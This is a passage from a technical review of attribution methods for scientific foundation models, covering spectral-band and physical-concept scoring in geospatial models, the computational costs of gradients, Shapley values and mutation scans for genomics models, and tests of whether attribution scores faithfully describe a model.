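Other researchers withhold bands and measure accuracy. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) reports that geospatial foundation models generally did worse with only red, green and blue. The drop was by far the largest on a dataset of burn scars, possibly because some scars are not visible in those colours. But *Finetuning Geospatial Foundation Model for Wildfire Scars in Himalayan Region* found that the first version of Prithvi, with 100 million parameters, mapped burn scars about as accurately with two or three bands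 as with six. The effect of losing a band also depends on the model's design. Dias and colleagues report that Flex, which turns each band into its own tokens before combining them, adapted better to missing bands than a standard vision transformer.

These results are consistent with the three-band example, in which a band can carry a lot of information and still be removed with little loss. Small hyperspectral models have the same redundancy. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* used explanations of a prize-winning soil model to build a second model that needed only 1 per cent of the input features and lost at most 5 per cent of the performance. But accuracy over a dataset does not measure a band's contribution to one prediction, and fine-tuning on fewer bands also changes the checkpoint.

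Comparing different models reveals even less about each band's contribution. *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (Chuc, 2025) found that a Meta image encoder given only red, green and blue bands beat the 300-million-parameter Prithvi-EO-2.0 on seven of 11 tasks. The encoders also differ in design and pretraining, so the result does not mean that Prithvi's infrared bands were useless.

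Xiao and colleagues come closer to scoring wavelengths for a large pretrained model. They froze DINOv2, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and trained small additions so it could process hyperspectral images of leaves. Each class has one learned token for every wavelength group, and the attention from these tokens to the image patches gives the scores. The overlap between the five highest-scoring wavelengths and the expected ones rose from 0.48 with two groups to 0.56 with ten, then fell to 0.54 with 20. These are attention scores rather than Shapley values, so they need not add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Matching expected wavelengths is again a test of plausibility.

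*An Explainable AI (XAI) Benchmark for Geospatial Foundation Models* (Alemohammad, Khallaghi and colleagues, 2025) may eventually fill the gap. It proposes testing whether a model has learned spectral features by using image chips with uniform spatial patterns from all the major land-cover classes. The test examines embeddings, so it would show what a model encodes but not which bands drive a given prediction.

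### Scoring physical concepts

She, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *PiCo*, replace bands with physical properties. PiCo, short for physics-informed concept probing, covers seven: the chlorophyll, water and dry matter in leaves, and the height, density, ground cover and leaf area of the canopy. Leaf area means the area of leaves above each unit of ground. The method has four steps:

1. Simulate satellite images of forests with known values of each property. She and colleagues made 21,000 from ten detailed 3D scenes, using a physical model of how light travels through vegetation.
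2. Pass the images through a frozen foundation model and train a linear probe on the embeddings to predict each property. The probe's weights w_k, scaled to length 1, give a direction v_k for property k.
3. Take the embedding e of a real image and compute v_k · e for each property, standardised over the training images. This reduces the embedding to seven numbers.
4. Train a classifier on the seven numbers and compute exact Shapley values from all 2⁷ = 128 subsets, filling in missing properties from other training images.

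They applied this to three models: Prithvi-EO-2.0; OlmoEarth, which was trained on optical and radar images; and DINOv3-Sat, which takes only the red, green and blue bands. On simulated scenes modelled on real sites, the projections from Prithvi-EO-2.0 and OlmoEarth correlated with the true dry matter and water content at 0.67 to 0.82. For DINOv3-Sat, the correlation was about zero for dry matter and weak for water.

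She and colleagues then replaced each input band except red, green and blue with its average value in Prithvi and OlmoEarth. This removed nearly all of the models' sensitivity to dry matter, which absorbs mainly short-wave infrared light. The researchers predicted that it would also make dry vegetation harder to tell from bare ground, and tested this on 1,472 field measurements in Australia. The table gives the relative fall in R², the share of variance explained.

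| Ground cover | OlmoEarth | Prithvi-EO-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Green vegetation | 11.2% | 6.4% |
| Dry vegetation | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Bare ground | 20.4% | 20.1% |

This test removes only one group of bands and does not compute a Shapley value, but it is the closest thing to a band-group score for real geospatial foundation models. Images with constant infrared bands are off-manifold inputs, which may account for some of the loss. This is less likely to explain why results worsened more for dry vegetation and bare ground than for green vegetation, because DINOv3-Sat, which never takes infrared input, also did worse than the other two models on those two types of cover.

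The Shapley values came from a separate test on German forests. OlmoEarth and Prithvi both placed oak above beech in water content, but water was the most important property for classifying both trees only with OlmoEarth, where its share of the importance was 0.31 for oak and 0.40 for beech. With Prithvi, chlorophyll was the most important. A band score could not have separated these properties as directly, because a single band responds to several of them.

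These values explain the classifier that uses only the seven properties, which kept about 93 per cent of the accuracy of the whole-embedding classifier for broad forest types, but only 70 to 83 per cent for species. Some of the information that distinguishes species therefore lies outside the seven properties, and PiCo does not score it. Overlap between properties is also a problem here, because ground cover and leaf area usually rise together, and filling in one without regard to the other can describe a forest that could not exist.

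The name of a property can also mislead. Spruce has dense foliage, but both models gave it the lowest projection for leaf area of any conifer. One study found that spruce also reflected the least near-infrared light, 17.9 per cent compared with 23.3 to 24.7 per cent for the other conifers. In the study's simulations, more leaves usually meant more reflected near-infrared light, but dense spruce crowns shade themselves and look darker. An ecologist who took the projection literally would conclude that spruce has few leaves, although the low projection may only indicate a dark canopy.

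## What the computation costs

Exact Shapley values for the forest classifier with seven inputs required only 128 evaluations, each almost instant. A foundation model may take a tenth of a second or more per run, and one explanation can require thousands of runs. Computing time therefore often rules out a method that would otherwise suit the question.

### Counting passes

We can compare how much computation methods need by counting forward-pass equivalents, where one equivalent is a single run of the model. A backward pass counts as about two, because it computes derivatives with respect to both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Attribution doesn't need the weight derivatives, so software that skips them can bring a backward pass closer to one.

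The table shows the computation needed to explain one input for K target outputs. The last two columns are for a sequence of 500 bases, with 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and ten orderings for Shapley values.

| Method | Forward-pass equivalents | 1 output | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 + 2K | 3 | 2,001 |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | m(1 + 2K) | 150 | 100,050 |
| Mutation scan of L bases | 1 + 3L | 1,501 | 1,501 |
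| Permutation Shapley, M orderings of n units | about Mn | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Gradient methods need a new backward pass for every output, while each run in a mutation scan shows how one mutation affects all the outputs. A plain gradient takes less compute than a scan if there are fewer than about 1.5L outputs, or 750 for this sequence. Integrated Gradients takes less than a scan only up to 14 outputs. Permutation Shapley takes a lot of compute for individual bases but is competitive for a few large units. Ten orderings of 13 spectral bands take about 130 runs, slightly fewer than the 150 for Integrated Gradients, and cover every output.

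The computation required for Integrated Gradients is proportional to the number of references. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports that a variant repeating the integration for each reference was about 100 times slower but had almost the same peak memory.

A scan covers all outputs at once only if the model produces them in one run. The first AlphaGenome does, but AlphaGenome 2 takes the cell type as an input, so scanning a sequence for 100 cell types takes 100 times as much computation as scanning it for one. Little of that computation can be shared between cell types because, as Gayoso and colleagues explain, the cell type affects the calculation from the earliest layers.

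*fastISM* (Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) timed these methods on small convolutional networks. Its Basset network had one output, while BPNet predicted a protein's binding at each of 1,000 positions and in total. The table gives the time in seconds for 100 sequences of 1,000 bases.

| Method | Basset, 1 output | BPNet, 1,001 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.04 | 41 |
| DeepSHAP, 10 references | 1.75 | 1,743 |
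| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 2.34 | 4,399 |
| Standard mutation scan | 27.4 | 46 |
| fastISM, a faster scan | 2.70 | 29 |

For Basset, pass counts predict that a standard scan will take 20 times as long as Integrated Gradients, but it actually took 12 times as long. For BPNet, Integrated Gradients was slower, as the formulas predict, and took 95 times as long as the scan. Pass counts are accurate enough to choose a method, but a researcher should time a few real explanations before reserving computers for a large job.

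### A budget for many checkpoints

Suppose a researcher wants to compare four training runs at ten checkpoints each, using 10,000 inputs from each of three datasets. That is 4 × 10 × 3 × 10,000 = 1.2 million explanations. At 0.1 seconds per forward pass and with one target output, the totals are:

| Method | Equivalents per input | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 100 |
| Shapley values, ten orderings of 13 bands | about 130 | 4,300 |
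| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 150 | 5,000 |
| Mutation scan of 500 bases | 1,501 | 50,000 |

On eight GPUs, the gradients would take half a day, Integrated Gradients 26 days and the scans almost nine months.

The number of inputs is usually the easiest thing to cut, because using fewer only makes the averages less precise, while dropping a training run or checkpoint removes a comparison. With 500 inputs per dataset instead of 10,000, the scans would take 2,500 GPU-hours, and the random error of each average would be about 4.5 times as large.

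A full scan of a million-base sequence is impractical even with fewer inputs. One sequence of 1,048,576 bases needs about 3.1 million passes, or 87 hours at 0.1 seconds each. Scanning all 1.2 million inputs at that length would take about 105 million GPU-hours.

### Run times of current models

In April 2026, GenomicsxAI, a community of genomics researchers, timed the first 450-million-parameter AlphaGenome model on seven kinds of GPU. The table gives times for the official version on three of them when it processes one sequence at a time. The last column multiplies the time per run by 3.1 million.

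| GPU | 131,000 bases | 1 million bases | Full scan of 1 million bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 0.03 s | 0.20 s | 7 days |
| A100 | 0.08 s | 0.68 s | 25 days |
| A40 | 0.16 s | 1.33 s | 48 days |

The same timings support counting a backward pass as two forward passes. A step that trains only AlphaGenome's output layer runs the rest of the model forwards but not backwards. On the H200, a step that trained all the weights took 3.2 to 3.5 times as long.

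Single-cell models can run on a desktop computer. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports 80,191 forward passes on Apple hardware in 14.8 hours. In its longest experiment, Geneformer took about 1.1 seconds per pass and scGPT took about 0.12. Choi used 0.17 GPU-hours to explain 500 images with a variant of Integrated Gradients, or 1.2 seconds per image. At that speed, 1.2 million images would take about 410 GPU-hours.

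Parameter count is a poor guide to run time. *ViroBench* (2026) measured how long models took to classify viruses on H200 GPUs, including the time to train a small classifier. Nucleotide Transformer v2 took 322 minutes with 50 million parameters and 586 minutes with 500 million, less than twice as long. Evo 2 took about 328 minutes with 7 billion parameters and nearly 1,490 minutes in a larger version.

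An organisation with enough computers can scan the whole human genome. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* published predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes. Running the model 9 billion times with million-base inputs would take about 490,000 GPU-hours at the H200 speed above. Other researchers can use the published predictions instead of repeating this work, but the Atlas covers only AlphaGenome and single changes to the reference genome. Anyone studying a fine-tuned checkpoint has to run new scans.

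### Memory

A forward pass can discard each layer's activations, the intermediate values it computes, once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs many of them again, so software keeps them in memory. For a million-base input on the H200, GenomicsxAI measured peak memory of 35 GB for running AlphaGenome and 87 GB for a full training step. The derivatives and the optimiser's records for 450 million weights would take only about 5 GB, so most of the difference comes from stored activations. An input gradient needs somewhat less memory than a training step because it can skip the derivatives for the weights.

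A mutation scan needs only forward passes, so it can run on a GPU with too little memory to compute a gradient. On GPUs with 48 GB of memory, AlphaGenome could make predictions from a million bases, but full training fit only up to about 262,000 bases. A researcher with one of these GPUs could still mutate a few hundred bases within a million-base input.

Gradient checkpointing reduces the memory needed for gradients by recomputing some activations instead of storing them all. In a network with 100 similar layers, the software can store the activations of every tenth layer and discard the rest. During the backward pass, it reruns ten layers at a time from the nearest stored values. It then holds about 20 layers' activations at once instead of 100, but needs roughly one extra forward pass per gradient. A plain gradient takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes instead of 3, and Integrated Gradients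 with 50 steps takes 200 instead of 150. The attribution scores are the same apart from rounding. Gradient checkpointing is unrelated to saved checkpoints of a model's weights.

Attention matrices grow much faster than other activations because they have an entry for every pair of tokens. At 16-bit precision, or two bytes per number, one head in one layer needs

8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 134 MB for 8,192 tokens, and

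1,048,576² × 2 bytes ≈ 2.2 TB for 1,048,576 tokens.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need 137 GB for its attention matrices even at the shorter length.

Fused attention code, such as FlashAttention, avoids storing these matrices by processing the tokens in blocks. For each query, it keeps only the largest raw score so far, m, and two running totals:

ℓ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m) and o = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m)vⱼ,

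where sⱼ is the raw score for position j and vⱼ its value vector. If a later block contains a larger score, the code updates m and rescales both totals. The head's output is o/ℓ. The attention weight on position j is exp(sⱼ − m)/ℓ, which requires the final m and ℓ, but by the time the code has those, it has already discarded the earlier scores. It therefore has no weights to return. Gradients still work because the backward pass recomputes each block.

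To get the attention from a single summary token, a researcher can save its query and all the keys, then calculate only that row of the attention matrix. For a million tokens, the row takes 2.1 MB per head and layer. *GenVarFormer* (2025), a paper on a model of gene expression in tumours, points out that fused code saves memory but computation still grows quadratically. Going from 8,192 to 1,048,576 tokens multiplies the attention computation by about 16,000.

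### Storing the scores

Attribution maps of a short sequence take little space, but maps of images or weather fields, and full mutation tables, can fill a data centre's disks. The figures in the table are based on two bytes per score and the same 1.2 million explanations.

| What is kept | Per input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One score per base for 500 bases | 1 kB | 1.2 GB |
| Every pixel in six bands, 224 × 224 pixels | 0.6 MB | 0.7 TB |
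| 1,500 mutants, each with 1,000 outputs | 3 MB | 3.6 TB |
| All 76 million input values of the weather model SFNO | 152 MB | 182 TB |

The AlphaGenome Atlas occupies a petabyte. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), it holds an average of about 27,000 predictions per variant. At four bytes per prediction, 9 billion variants would take up 0.97 petabytes, close to the published size.

DeepMind also offers a single score for each variant. It first condenses AlphaGenome's predictions into ten numbers, one for each kind of measurement, such as splicing or DNA accessibility. A small network then combines these with eight other features, including how well evolution has conserved the base. The table of final scores takes 88.5 GB, and the SHAP values that divide each score among the features take 283.9 GB. A geneticist can see from the SHAP values that splicing drives a variant's score, but would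 need the full predictions to find out in which tissue.

The common 16-bit storage format keeps about three significant digits and turns values below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ into zero. Gradients spread over millions of inputs can be that small, so it is safer to rescale each map before saving it and record the scaling factor. Keeping only the top 1 per cent of scores saves more space, but makes it impossible to check whether contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) or to find weak effects that recur across many inputs. Storing totals for each gene, region or band preserves the sum and loses only the detail within each unit.

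### Scanning fewer bases

The simplest way to speed up a scan is to restrict it to a window. Scanning 2,000 bases around a promoter within AlphaGenome's million-base input takes 6,001 runs, or 20 minutes on an H200 instead of the seven days needed for the full input. Bases outside the window get no scores, but the model still uses them to make its predictions. Shortening the input to 131,000 bases would cut the time to under three minutes, but it would remove distant regulatory DNA, which could change the prediction being explained.

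Scanning is still practical for short promoters. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* reports scanning 80 positions with 240 mutants per promoter. The resulting motifs largely agreed with those from Grad-CAM but were better defined. *Sequence–activity mapping and model-guided engineering of the phenol-responsive DmpR–Po σ54 promoter* reports scanning 1,000 versions of a bacterial promoter at all 156 positions, which produced 468,000 mutants. At 0.1 seconds per mutant, this would take 13 hours.

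Researchers can also choose mutations by relevance. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* tested only the single-letter variants found in people in its data, within a window of 49,152 bases. A full scan would have needed 147,456 mutants per gene. Testing only these variants is enough to explain why the model's predictions differ between those people, but it gives no score to a regulatory site that never varies among them.

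Scoring larger units of input saves even more computation. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) does this with Caduceus, a DNA model with 7.7 million parameters and an input of 131,072 bases. It replaces each annotated regulatory element with Ns, the letter for an unknown base, so each element takes one run regardless of its length. This method doesn't score individual bases within an element, and a long stretch of Ns may be an off-manifold input. To score single bases, the paper uses Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, which takes the equivalent of about 60 forward passes, compared with 393,217 for a full scan.

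### Reusing unchanged activations

A convolutional network combines only nearby positions at each layer, so most of its activations stay the same after a single mutation. fastISM saves the activations for the original sequence and recalculates only those the mutation can affect. In a Basset-like network with a 1,000-base input, a mutation changes 19 positions in the first layer. Nair and colleagues calculated that this reduces the work per mutant from 271 million operations to 15.5 million, a factor of 17.

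The measured speed-up for Basset was 10 times for sequences of 1,000 bases and 15 times for 2,000. For BPNet it was only 1.6 to 2.1 times, because its later filters combine widely separated positions, which quickly spreads the effect of a mutation. The method loses no accuracy because it skips only calculations whose results it already has.

*Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* (Schreiber, Kundaje and colleagues, 2022) describes Yuzu, a program that pools the changes different mutations make to a layer's input, runs the pools through the convolution and then separates the results. Laboratories do something similar when they mix samples from many people and work out the individual results from a few pools. With pooling, the number of convolution runs does not depend on the length of the sequence. Schreiber and colleagues report total speed-ups of more than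 ten times on several common networks. They also note that fastISM needs large batches to be fast, which takes more memory.

Neither method helps much with a standard transformer, because in the first layer attention can already carry the effect of a mutation to every position. A model with a causal mask is a partial exception, because a mutation at position i leaves the activations before i unchanged. Averaged over all mutation positions, the model can reuse about half of the computation outside attention.

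### Learned explainers and faster Shapley estimates

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, to produce Shapley values directly. Training repeatedly removes random sets of inputs from an example, runs the original model, and adjusts the explainer so its scores predict the change in output. The objective uses the same weights as KernelSHAP. Once trained, the explainer needs only one forward pass of its own per input, and Jethani and colleagues report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude on tables and images.

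Training the explainer takes many runs of the original model. If training takes 5 million runs and ordinary estimation takes 1,000 runs per input, the explainer starts to save work after 5,000 inputs. In the budget above, each checkpoint has 30,000 inputs, so an explainer could save work, but the researcher would need a separate one for each of the 40 checkpoints because each checkpoint is a different function. Starting each explainer from the previous one would be faster, but it might carry over old errors and make two checkpoints look more alike than they are.

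The explainer's errors can be hard to notice. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes an adjustment that spreads any shortfall equally among the n inputs:

φᵢ = gᵢ + (1/n)[v(all inputs) − Σⱼ gⱼ],

where gᵢ is the explainer's raw score for input i. The adjusted scores always have the right total, even if every gᵢ is wrong, so checking the total reveals nothing. It is better to compute accurate Shapley values for a small random sample of inputs and compare them with the explainer's scores, repeating this for each dataset.

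Improved sampling does not require training a second network. In the three-band crop example, one ordering paired with its reverse gives the exact score for the red-edge band, whereas 625 independent orderings would still leave a random error of 0.01. Pairing saves less computation when three or more inputs interact at once.

Sparse interaction methods assume that only a few combinations of inputs matter. The same crop classifier needs four terms, one for each band and one for the overlap between red-edge and near-infrared. Once the terms are known, splitting each interaction equally among its inputs gives the Shapley values. A DNA sequence divided into 100 regions has 5,050 single and pairwise terms. If only 20 are large, compressed sensing can in principle recover them from a few hundred suitable model runs. When many weak interactions matter, or the important ones involve more regions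 than the method allows for, the method can assign their effects to the wrong terms. A good test is to use the recovered terms to predict the model's output for new combinations, because poor predictions mean the sparse description is inadequate.

### Screening with gradients

A gradient can also replace a mutagenesis scan or help choose where to run one. In *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) use a linear estimate of each mutation's effect, Gᵢₖ − Gᵢₚ, which is the gradient for the new base k at position i minus the gradient for the original base p. For 500 bases, this takes 3 forward-pass equivalents instead of 1,501, or about 500 times less compute, but it misses any nonlinear change in the model's output between one base and another.

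Following the gradient for part of the way towards a mutation can capture some of the curvature. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* describes integrating gradients along a path towards a sequence made entirely of one letter, such as G. The researchers tuned the path's length on 412 RNA transcripts and found that agreement with real scans depended on the model's complexity. A change in the approximate scores between checkpoints might therefore come from a change in the approximation's accuracy. Running real scans on a few sequences at each checkpoint would show whether it did.

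A researcher could compute one gradient for a million-base input and mutate only the 1,000 highest-ranking bases. This takes about 3,000 passes, roughly a thousandth of a full scan, and gives exact mutation effects for those bases. But it misses any base whose gradient is near zero, such as the mismatched base in a nearly complete motif. Mutating 300 of the remaining bases at random would help estimate how much was missed. If none has a large effect, the researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining bases do. That could still be nearly 10,000 bases, so the test cannot rule out a few important omissions.

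*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a similar approach for the internal parts of language models. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. On a model with 410 million parameters, it took 0.8 seconds per prompt, or 2.2 seconds with a second-order correction for curvature. In two larger tests, correcting only the connections flagged as unreliable added at most 20 per cent to the run time and still made the most important corrections.

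## Testing whether the scores describe the model

Attribution software returns a score for every input even if the model has learned nothing, and wrong scores can look as convincing as right ones. Scores are plausible if they match what experts already believe, and faithful if they match what the model responds to. Only experiments on the model can establish faithfulness. These range from a few lines of code to hundreds of training runs, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first and drop any attribution method that clearly fails them.

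### Random scores and shuffled inputs

The simplest control is a map of random numbers, run through every later test alongside the real maps. If a method's map does no better than the random one, the tests give no evidence that its scores describe the model. The random map should group its high scores the way the real map does. If a method highlights one stretch of 20 bases, the random map should highlight another stretch of 20 bases, because masking 20 scattered bases damages the sequence differently.

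A map can look good without using the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that an edge detector, which needs neither a model nor training data, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. For DNA, a map that always highlights the middle of the sequence can look good for a similar reason, since many datasets centre each sequence on the peak of the laboratory signal.

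To set a threshold for peaks, a researcher can shuffle the letters of a sequence 1,000 times and record each copy's highest score. A peak in the real sequence is poor evidence of a motif if the shuffled copies often have peaks as high. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) includes random scores and shuffled sequences among its minimum standards for genomics papers. High scores on shuffled DNA don't prove that a method is wrong, because shuffling preserves the mix of letters, and the models that Han and Kim tested responded to that mix. When the scores describe a network of genes, the shuffle should also preserve each gene's number of links.

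### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues' best-known test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones. They started at the output of an image classifier and worked back towards the input, computing a new map at each stage. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly reassigned labels until the networks memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. A map that describes what a model has learned should change in both tests.

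Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from the reference, so a pixel where that factor is zero scores zero whatever the weights are.

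A method can pass this randomization test just because its scores are noisy, so the test favours noisy methods, including plain gradients. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets an excellent result on the usual similarity measure, because two independent noise maps have nothing in common.

A faithful method can also appear to fail a randomisation test. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, so the grass should score zero whether or not the later layers are randomised. Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the outputs stayed clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly on the randomisation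 tests, yet clearly beat gradient methods when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a randomisation test built on a different task.

The test is therefore useful for rejecting methods whose maps hardly change under complete randomisation, but not for ranking the methods that pass. With a probe on a frozen model, a researcher can randomise the probe and the model separately. If a map hardly changes when only the probe is randomised, it probably describes the embeddings in general, not the prediction.

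### Agreement between methods

Researchers usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the scores, or Jaccard similarity, which compares only the highest ones. If two methods each pick their top 20 bases and have k in common, the Jaccard similarity is k/(40 − k), so sharing ten bases, half of each method's picks, gives 0.33.

Rank correlation can understate how well two attribution methods agree on DNA, because most bases have little effect. Suppose two methods agree perfectly on the 15 bases of a motif in a 500-base sequence. The other 485 scores are close to zero, and the methods rank them in unrelated orders. The expected rank correlation is only about 0.09, although a biologist would draw the same conclusion from either map.

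Agreement between methods is also weak evidence when the methods are similar. The original LRP rules are nearly equivalent to Input×Gradient, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. Methods that use the same reference are also subject to the same errors from it.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves, which Ma and colleagues used to compare SSI with other methods, test a map against the model's own output. With n inputs, the area under a deletion curve is

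A = [f(x⁽⁰⁾) + f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)] / (n + 1),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with its k highest-scoring parts replaced. A small area is better for deletion, and a large one for insertion, which restores the parts in the same order. The useful number in either case is the margin over a random ranking of the same shape, since the raw area also depends on how easily the output moves.

These curves test only the order of the scores. Scores of 10 and 1 give the same curve as scores of 1.1 and 1, so a good result doesn't support a claim that one base contributes ten times as much as another.

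### How masking biases the curves

Replacing parts of an input removes information and also creates an input unlike those the model was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images, not from missing information.

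This biases the test rather than just adding noise, because methods produce masks of different shapes. Masking with a speckled map leaves thousands of small holes in an image, while masking with a smooth map removes one solid area, and the network may react to the holes themselves. DNABERT-2 has a similar problem. In Han and Kim's experiment, replacing 100 bases with N more than doubled the number of tokens. A map with scattered peaks probably breaks up more tokens than one with a single peak, and this disruption can improve its test score.

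The replacement value also affects which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement. The paper also proved that the ranking can change in this way even for linear models. Replacing inputs with zero favours Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, while adding random noise favours plain gradients.

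The earlier function f = 10x₁ + x₂ at the point (0.1, 5) shows why. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 1, and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5. Adding noise with an average size of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 5 when added to x₁ and 0.5 when added to x₂. Scores therefore do well on the zero test if they correctly measure contribution, and on the noise test if they correctly measure sensitivity.

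Insertion rankings were more stable in Picard and colleagues' tests, but this was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Maps therefore score well mostly by making the image look normal again quickly. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) adds that insertion tends to favour broad maps and should not be the only basis for a ranking.

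In Picard and colleagues' comparison, no replacement both removed information well and kept the image realistic. A researcher can still limit the bias by repeating the test with several replacements, using random masks of matching shape, and checking the output when everything is replaced. If that output is high, the deletion curve can fall only a little, whatever the ranking.

### Comparison with known answers

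Functions simple enough to work out by hand, such as min(1, x₁ + x₂), give the clearest test because any error must come from the method. A network trained on artificial data is a more realistic test, but it may not have learned the intended rule. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes networks trained on pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label. The maps mostly highlighted the object that determined the label. The equations of the Lorenz-63 system gave a separate correct answer for each family of methods.

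With real data, the known answer is usually a laboratory annotation, such as the position of a binding site. Comparing the scores with the annotation tests the model and the method together. A match is good evidence for both, but a mismatch may mean that the method is wrong or that the model relies on something else. Oh and Jin (2026) add in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that such a comparison supports a map only if we assume that the model already tracks the phenomenon.

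### Retraining without the top inputs

Hooker and colleagues designed Remove and Retrain, or ROAR, to separate lost information from unfamiliar images. It has four steps:

1. Compute scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset.
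4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss when the removed pixels are random.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. When inputs were removed in ranked order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which would wrongly suggest that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

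On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods did much better. Both combine maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, one by averaging the squared scores and the other by taking the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

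ROAR evaluates a retrained network instead of the one being explained, so it measures what information remains in the dataset. If two inputs carry the same information, removing the one that the original model used may not lower the new model's accuracy. Retraining on fewer spectral bands has the same problem. The mask can also leak information. If the highest-scoring pixels outline a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits this finding to the ROAD paper, which replaced retraining with more careful filling of the holes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the blurriness of the maps also biases both tests.

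The full procedure takes too much computation for most large models. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 sets of scores at five levels of removal, with five runs of each, so they needed 450 networks for every set of photographs. Pretraining Evo 2 that many times is impractical. Retraining only a probe is feasible, but the frozen model underneath has still not been trained on the altered inputs, which is the problem that ROAR was meant to solve.

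### An audit of three DNA models

Zhou and colleagues ran several of these tests on larger models. They fine-tuned DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 to recognise DNA that binds each of five proteins, using about 289,000 training sequences and 11,500 test sequences. They then compared DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, mutation scans, the categorical Jacobian and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of one input. The known answers came from more than 88,000 sequences with annotated binding sites.

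A site's recovery is the overlap between its annotation and the stretch of the same length with the highest total score. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Annotated sequences | Model accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | strong, clear motif | 42,736 | 95.0% | median above 0.5 |
| MAX | strong, clear motif | 31,557 | 88.5% | median 0.2–0.4 |
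| GATA1 | short, variable motif | 10,404 | 94.1% | median 0.2–0.4; near 0 for the Jacobian |
| TBP | binds DNA rich in A and T | 2,313 | 85.3% | near 0 |
| SP1 | binds DNA rich in G and C | 1,808 | 87.2% | near 0 |

All five methods recovered CTCF sites reasonably well but almost never recovered those of SP1 or TBP. It was still easy to find individual sequences where a map matched the site exactly. A paper that showed only those examples would overstate how well the method works.

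The methods also disagreed with one another. The highest average rank correlation was 0.373, between mutation scans and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021, between Integrated Gradients and the Jacobian. The highest Jaccard similarity for the top 20 bases was 0.494, between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. This means that the two methods shared about 13 of their top 20, not fewer than half, as Zhou and colleagues interpret it.

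Zhou and colleagues ran deletion tests on Nucleotide Transformer v3 by replacing bases with N. Mutation scans caused the steepest fall in the model's output for CTCF, and Integrated Gradients had the smallest area under the deletion curve for most proteins. For SP1 and TBP, every method had an area close to 1, and the researchers conclude that no method reliably found the features behind these predictions. But an area close to 1 also means that the model's output stayed high when nearly all the bases were Ns, so no ranking of the bases could have done much better.

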